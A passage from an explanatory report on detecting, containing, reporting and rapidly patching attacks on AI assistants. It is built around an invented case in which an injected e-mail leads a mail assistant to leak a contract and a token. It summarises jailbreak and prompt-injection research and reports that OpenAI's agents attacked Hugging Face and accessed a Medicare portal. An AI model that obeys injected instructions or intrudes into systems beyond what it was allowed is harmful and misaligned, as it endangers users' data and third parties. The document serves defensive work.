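The hypothetical detector that examines every request raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so automatic action is worthwhile only if H is more than about 111 times C. If the company runs the detector only on requests that send a file outside the company, it raises 9 true alerts and 20 false ones, and H needs to be only a little over twice C. With two independent signals, there are about 8 true alerts and 1 false one, so automatic action is worthwhile even if H is well below C.

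H is smaller than the total harm of an attack. If the file has already gone, suspending the assistant prevents only what the attacker would have done next. C depends on how much the action interrupts. Suppose each alert blocks an employee from using the assistant for 30 minutes until an analyst has looked at it. With a thousand false alerts a day, staff would lose 500 hours of access daily. Holding back a single message for the same time would be much less disruptive, because the employee could continue with other work.

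An attacker can also exploit automatic containment. If one suspicious e-mail shuts the assistant down for the whole company, an outsider could shut it down repeatedly by sending more. Automatic actions should therefore affect as little as possible, be easy to reverse, and expire unless someone renews them. Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest considering how long a measure is meant to last, which may range from an emergency fix that someone must remove within hours to a permanent solution.

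A person should decide on broader measures, and the company has to choose that person in advance. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department is consulted. Because consulting a lawyer at 09:15 would take longer than the theft did, the company can agree with its lawyers beforehand on when the commander may act alone.

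### What the playbooks cover

A playbook is an organisation's plan for a particular kind of incident. OWASP's guide, published in July 2025, supplements existing incident procedures. It has separate advice for attacks on AI systems, on their supply chains and on outside model providers. It defines an AI incident broadly enough to include failures with no attacker, such as when an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy.

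Many of OWASP's steps, such as cleaning the training data or retraining the model to resist attacks, require control of the model, so they are most useful to developers and organisations that run their own models. The company with the mail assistant can still quarantine sessions, limit the number of requests and replace keys. It can also follow OWASP's advice to warn staff against copying the assistant's output into critical work during an incident.

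CoSAI's framework, which OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced in November 2025, is more specific about agents and memory. It also contains sample playbooks in the CACAO format, which software can read and partly carry out. In the sample for prompt injection, the response depends on where the instructions came from. If a user typed them, the playbook suspends the session. If they were in a retrieved document, it filters or removes the document. If they were in the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline.

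This sample playbook would have been a poor plan for message 3307. It begins by scanning for known attack patterns, and a similar scan had already given the message a low score. Its branch for retrieved text deals with the document, alerts the security team, records the incident and ends. The playbook has no step for checking whether the agent has already acted, such as by sending a token to a stranger. A company could start from it but would have to add the missing steps, including recovery and notification.

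CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes guidance on how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information with the agency and its partners through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). The guidance can help a company decide what to tell others about message 3307, but the company needs another guide for cleaning the assistant's memory. Sharing information through the JCDC also doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report to a regulator.

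CoSAI has since published guidance on MCP security and a framework for shared responsibility (CoSAI, 2026). The 2025 framework already made providers responsible for the model's robustness and built-in guardrails, and the organisations that use the model responsible for detecting incidents. The AI supplement that NIST is considering for SP 800-61 would overlap with both OWASP's and CoSAI's guides.

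### Reporting duties

Nelson and colleagues note that governments frequently introduce new notification rules. CoSAI lists laws for critical infrastructure, finance, health and personal data, as well as breach laws in all 50 US states, and recommends getting legal advice. The following duties are among the most relevant to AI systems:

| Law | Who reports | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
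| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 25 May 2018 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
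| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

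The EU originally planned to apply the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to two later dates, the first for uses such as recruitment and the second for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's incident-reporting article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

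Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice sets limits ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain other harms. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, is 5 days.

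The theft of the contract probably wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act, but it would fall under the GDPR because the file contained private phone numbers. European data-protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. In the invented case, the company became aware at 09:25, when the analyst confirmed what was in the file. It therefore has until 09:25 three days later to report the breach to the data-protection authority, even if that period includes a weekend. It can send an incomplete report by then and add details afterwards. If the theft puts the supplier's staff at high risk, the company must also tell them without undue delay.

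### Time to detect, contain and notify

Time to detect is the period from the attacker's first action until the defenders recognise the attack. Time to contain is the period from that recognition until the attacker can do no more harm, and time to notify is the period from recognition until the affected people or authorities hear about the attack. Some organisations measure all three from the attacker's first action, so their containment and notification times aren't comparable with those defined here.

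The figures can change during an investigation. At 09:15 the mail assistant's team could have believed it had detected the attack within seconds. When it learned that the theft had happened at 16:30 the previous day, the time to detect became nearly 17 hours. The team withdrew outside sending 11 minutes after the alert, but the stolen token worked until 10:40, so the time to contain was 86 minutes. The supplier heard about the attack after a little over two hours.

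A team's average time to detect attacks can rise when the team gets better at finding them, because the average leaves out attacks that nobody finds. Suppose a team finds nine attacks in a month, each after one hour, so its average is one hour. The next month it finds another nine just as quickly, and a new search also reveals one that began 90 days earlier. The average rises to about nine days, even though the team has found an attack it would previously have missed.

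An AI provider may be able to measure little of an attack's timeline, as Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 shows. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, reports that Anthropic detected the group using Claude for break-ins in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Containment therefore took up to ten days, at least for the accounts Anthropic found. The time to detect can't be calculated from these dates, because that also requires the date of the group's first malicious request. Banning an account also doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so each victim still had to contain the attack on its own systems.

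In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it must have detected the attack within five days of the start. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

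The delay was much longer when AI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September. Based on these months alone, OpenAI's time to detect was between 32 and 91 days, and its time to notify was between one and 60 days. Unless the portal's operators had noticed the access themselves, they could not have begun investigating until at least 63 days after it happened. If they kept logs for only 30 days, the records of the access would have been gone by then.

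## Using one detected attack to block others like it

After containing the theft of the contract, the mail assistant's team has the text of message 3307 and a record of what the assistant did with it. The team can use both to update the guardrail so that it blocks similar messages, including reworded versions from other attackers. Researchers call this rapid response if it happens within hours or days of a new attack.

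Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, first set out the idea for jailbreaks. The argument for it has four premises:

1. No fixed defence stops every attack.
2. Attacks come in families, so an example of one attack helps defenders stop others.
3. Defenders notice successful attacks soon.
4. The harm that attackers do before the update is tolerable.

Defenders can keep the harm tolerable by updating their defences after each new attack, even if they never find a defence that stops every attack.

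The best-supported claim is that no fixed defence stops everything. Attackers who adapted got past all 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Attackers may not need much skill. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, on 100 harmful prompts. LlamaGuard stopped 72% of them in plain English but only 12% after the researchers put them into a form it hadn't seen in training.

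### Stopping the rest of a family

Peng and colleagues measured how much one example helps a defence block similar attacks. They used six published jailbreak strategies and three models, each with a guardrail that reads incoming prompts. For each strategy, they showed the defence one or a few successful examples, let it update, and then tried two kinds of new attack. Some used the same strategy to make a different harmful request. Others used a changed version of the strategy, as an attacker might after the original stopped working.

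One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had a language model write more. It summarised the strategy in the example and then imitated it for other harmful requests, in 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers compared five ways of using the results:

- writing search patterns that match the attacks
- training the guardrail further on the attacks and on harmless prompts
- training a simple classifier on lists of numbers that represent the prompts
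- showing the guardrail the five most similar known attacks whenever it checks a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each prompt

Further training worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of the changed versions more than 15-fold. Search patterns also cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against the changed versions. About 12% of all the new attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the guardrail on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

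The researchers chose the changed versions of the attack themselves, but a real attacker can study the updated guardrail and look for attacks it misses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company updates its defences may design attacks to exploit that update method.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on attacks from human testers. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's name for a set of protections, introduced with Claude Opus 4, that are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing by date and trained a guardrail on imitations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

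Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because a company can learn only from attacks that have already happened. But the testers wrote the newer prompts against the old guardrail and had no chance to adapt to the new one, so the test probably overstates how long such an improvement would last.

The breadth of a family of attacks also matters. Some of the best evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has updated its guardrail mostly automatically since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Sangfor's own staff, reports results for six new threats. Three were new disguises for familiar harmful requests, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not learned to recognise, such as help with illegal gambling. The paper gives each version of the guardrail an F1 score out of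 100, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

Each update worked against the threat it was meant for but did little against the others. The original guardrail scored 52 on gambling, 60 after three updates for other threats, and 99 after the update for gambling. The improvement carried over better to attacks within the same family. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks that used the same three disguises, although Sangfor had not trained it on them.

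Some updates mainly reduced false alarms. For example, the original guardrail caught 97% of the attacks that used role-play as a disguise, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless requests in the same test. The updated version caught slightly more of the attacks and flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless requests.

### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

If families are narrow, a defender may learn very little from a large collection of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a related setting, where developers attack their own agent before release and train it to resist the attacks that succeed. The researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model. The tools worked on 560 practice tasks, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

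| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the original agent | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the strongest of three new attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The agent that trained on the larger collection was therefore easier to hijack. A difference of eight tasks could partly be chance, and the researchers had picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. Both agents had been retrained, so the comparison doesn't show that training on the larger collection was worse than not retraining at all.

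He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tools' tendency to reuse a trick that works in different words. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, which a tool can create without changing the trick. They built a system that instead rewards the attacking tool for finding a new kind of trick. Against agents retrained in this way, attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

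This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that more imitations make a guardrail better. The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues tested the guardrail on the families it had trained on, including changed versions, while He and colleagues tested their agents on attacks the agents had not trained on. Repetition can help a defender block one family thoroughly without protecting against another.

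The mail assistant's team should therefore group the attacks it detects by how they work before using them for training. If 3,000 of the 3,650 bypasses in a year are rewordings of message 3307, the team has 3,000 examples of one weakness and at most 650 of any others.

### Noticing the first success

All these tests start with attacks that someone already knows about. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not while the model is writing it, because a careful review may be too slow or expensive to finish before the user sees the answer. In their benchmark, they used a separate language model to classify which attacks had succeeded and treated its classifications as correct. A real company might never learn that an attack had succeeded, because detection is unreliable.

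However, rapid response doesn't require a detector that catches every attack. Suppose the mail assistant's 10 daily bypasses all belong to one family, and a later check has a 10% chance of catching each of them. If the chances are independent, the check has a 65% chance of catching at least one attack on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. The team can then use that example to block others in the family.

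The check may miss every attack in a family for the same reason. It will probably also miss a kind of attack that arrives only once a month.

A company can improve its chances of finding new attacks by using several sources. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes monitors that review conversations afterwards. These monitors sometimes reveal new jailbreaks, and they help Anthropic estimate how often attacks get past the guardrail and how often it blocks harmless requests.

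Anthropic also offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. In an earlier public challenge, the four people who succeeded on all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average, so the top reward would have come to about $520 an hour. Anthropic planned, in part, to run its monitors on the programme's traffic to see whether they detected the people who got past the guardrail. This is a useful test because the reports show which attacks the monitors should have detected. But people who report attacks for a reward may use different methods from people who keep them secret.

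Anthropic hired outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys. It also planned to compare black-market prices for jailbreaks with what it pays people who report them, because people have less reason to report a jailbreak if they can sell it for more.

Cisco's system collects reports of new attacks every night from research papers, security blogs and other sources. Swanda and colleagues give each report a priority score:

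priority = (T + 0.5 × M + S + 0.5 × E) / 3

Here T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is the ease of carrying out the attack. If each is scored from 0 to 5, a paper without peer review that describes an easy attack on popular models might have T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4, which gives an overall priority of about 3.7 out of 5. Reports above a set threshold go to an analyst.

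A company that learns from published or reported attacks can get an example of an attack before any of its customers has suffered it. Cisco can also write training examples from a report's description instead of waiting to collect enough real ones. But this approach cannot help with an attack that nobody has published or reported.

Sangfor mainly learns from its own customers' traffic. Its staff collect at least 30 examples of a new threat, using software that looks for groups of requests unlike anything in the guardrail's training data. Even if all 10 of the mail assistant's daily bypasses belonged to one family and the team recognised every one, the team would need three days to collect 30 examples.

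If software alone decides when to update, it may never learn to block attacks that look ordinary. Yang and colleagues' system flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them, and in their own tests it typically needed only two rounds of training to adapt to a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary, so it never learned to block them.

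### Turning an example into an update

How long an update takes depends on what Cisco changes. Swanda and colleagues can write and release a signature quickly, so they start with one while they train a better classifier. They run the new signature on the stored prompts to see what else it would block, test it with the complete guardrail, and then release it to customers gradually. Previous versions stay available, so Cisco can return to one immediately if the update causes trouble.

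A new classifier takes days to weeks because its effects are harder to predict. Cisco runs the new classifier alongside the existing one and compares their decisions before letting it block anything. Swanda and colleagues report that use by customers has validated the system, but they give no measured detection rates or response times, so their paper is better evidence of how a company can organise this work than of how well it succeeds.

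In its test, Anthropic trained the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in one to two hours, but noted that deploying it could take days. Its plan allows one to ten days to adjust the classifiers, and weeks to months when an attack reveals a more basic weakness.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more basic weakness in Anthropic's earlier guardrails, which adding more examples would not have fixed. The guardrails checked requests and answers separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless without the request. The researchers replaced this design with a classifier that reads both together. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per query, though this comparison is based on only two such findings in the new design.

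Sangfor gives the most detailed times. In its system, Ming and colleagues report, a typical update takes about 16 hours:

1. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples.
2. Language models take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
3. Software takes three hours to check the examples and select the most useful, especially those that the current guardrail gets wrong.
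4. Training takes six hours.

Some updates need another eight hours of training, for a total of 24. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat and could handle three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. The staff took over the other after the system failed on it twice. That attack was in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

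These times measure only the repair and exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so an attack spread over a long conversation would need another method.

A fast update can also make a guardrail block more harmless requests. After Anthropic trained its guardrail on the imitations, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless biology to correct this. On the mail assistant's traffic, even a rise of 0.1 percentage points would block another 1,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most 10 attacks.

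Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. It trains each version from the same original model, using the examples it has kept from all earlier updates, so it can discard a bad update without affecting the next.

Attackers could also try to influence the updates. For example, an outsider might send the mail assistant hundreds of crude attacks disguised as invoices, hoping that the guardrail would learn to block real invoices. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat, partly to make such poisoning harder. A company that cut the two hours of staff time would therefore make its guardrail easier to manipulate.

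### What each day of delay costs

The mail assistant lets through 10 attacks a day, or 300 in 30 days. Suppose they all belong to one new family, the team takes three days to detect it and one day to repair the guardrail, and the repair reduces successful attacks 15-fold. Then 40 attacks succeed in the first four days and about 17 in the other 26 (26 × 10/15), for a total of about 57 instead of 300.

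If detection takes one day instead of three, the total is 20 + 28 × 10/15, or about 39. The table gives the results for some other delays:

| Days to detect | Days to repair | Reduction after repair | Successful attacks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never detected | No repair | None | 300 |
| 21 | 1 | 15-fold | 225 |
| 3 | 10 | 15-fold | 141 |
| 3 | 1 | 15-fold | 57 |
| 3 | 1 | 240-fold | 41 |
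| 1 | 1 | 15-fold | 39 |

Each extra day of delay allows a little over nine more successful attacks. Detecting the family two days sooner prevents slightly more attacks than improving the repair from 15-fold to 240-fold. Once a repair works fairly well, the team would do better to work on detecting attacks sooner.

The 15-fold figure comes from a test of jailbreaks, and we are assuming it also applies to injected e-mails. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that all the attacks belong to one family and that the attackers never switch to another. If the 10 daily attacks came equally from five families and the team found only one of them, the other four would still produce 240 successes in the month, and the total would be about 251. If the attackers instead used one family at a time and switched to a new one every 10 days, the team would have to start again after each switch. With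 three days to detect each family and one to repair, the total would be about 132.

### When one success is too many

In every row of the table, some attacks succeed before the repair. This may be tolerable if each successful attack loses the company one contract, but not if a single success could cause a catastrophe. In that case, reducing the number of successes helps less than one might expect.

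Suppose each successful attack has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. With 300 successes, the chance of at least one disaster is about 95%. With 57 it is about 44%, and with 39 it is about 32%. Suppose the team took one day to detect the family and one day to repair the guardrail, and the repair then worked perfectly. There would still be an 18% chance of disaster from the 20 successes in those two days.

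Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to be more useful when an attacker has to work with the model over a long period, or is likely to test a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous. In these cases, defenders may notice the jailbreak while the harm is still small. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response inadequate on its own if one harmful answer could directly cause substantial harm.

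Anthropic used rapid response as part of its protection against people building weapons, a potentially catastrophic harm. It reasoned that someone without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the company time to close a jailbreak before the person finished. It also relied on the guardrail to make jailbreaks hard to find. In the earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the guardrail on the first question, but only four did so on all eight.

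Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The gaps between those days would seriously hinder someone who needed help every day for two months, but would matter much less to someone who could get a complete plan in one afternoon and carry it out without the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident how likely this was, and that its protection was weaker where a small amount of help would be enough.

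The mail assistant's company can make a similar judgement about each of the assistant's tools. Losing a few price lists before the guardrail is updated may be acceptable. But if the assistant could also make bank transfers, one injected instruction might empty an account before the team had any example to learn from. The company would need an employee to approve every transfer, however quickly it could update the guardrail.
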